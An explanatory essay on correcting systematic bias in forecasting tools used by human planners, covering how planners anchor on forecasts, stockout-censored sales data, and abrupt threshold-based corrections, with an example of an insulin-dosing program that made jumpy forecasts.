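If a tool's forecasts run 20 units too high on average, software can subtract 20 before the planner sees them. Statistically, this is the simplest improvement a company can make, but we lack good evidence on how it affects operators' reliance.

Correcting a tool's forecast should help even people who don't notice that the forecast is influencing them. Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 units and intends to ignore the tool, but still moves a tenth of the way towards its forecast. A forecast of 140 would raise her estimate to 104, while a corrected forecast of 120 would raise it only to 102. Unlike a warning, the correction requires no effort or self-control from her.

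Correcting the tool's bias helps users who complain that its forecasts are consistently too high or too low, rather than randomly wrong, as long as the company tells them about the change so that they stop making their own corrections. They may still call the tool inaccurate for a while, because trust can take time to catch up with performance.

The software needs accurate outcome data to learn from. Recorded sales understate demand on days when stock runs out, so a tool that learns from them will lower its forecasts, and the planner will order less and run out again. The correction should exclude those days unless the company can estimate what it would have sold.

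Sudden changes in a correction are another risk. Suppose a rule subtracts the average error only when it exceeds 15 units. A rise in that error from 14.9 to 15.1 would then change the correction from zero to 15.1. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes a real program with this kind of jump. In a simulation, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in one value led two versions of the program to forecast blood sugar levels of 140 and 223 mg/dL. The higher forecast triggered a larger dose of insulin for a meal whose effect was already fading. A correction that grows gradually with the average error avoids such jumps. Running the old and new versions on the same past data can reveal other jumps before anyone acts on the forecasts.
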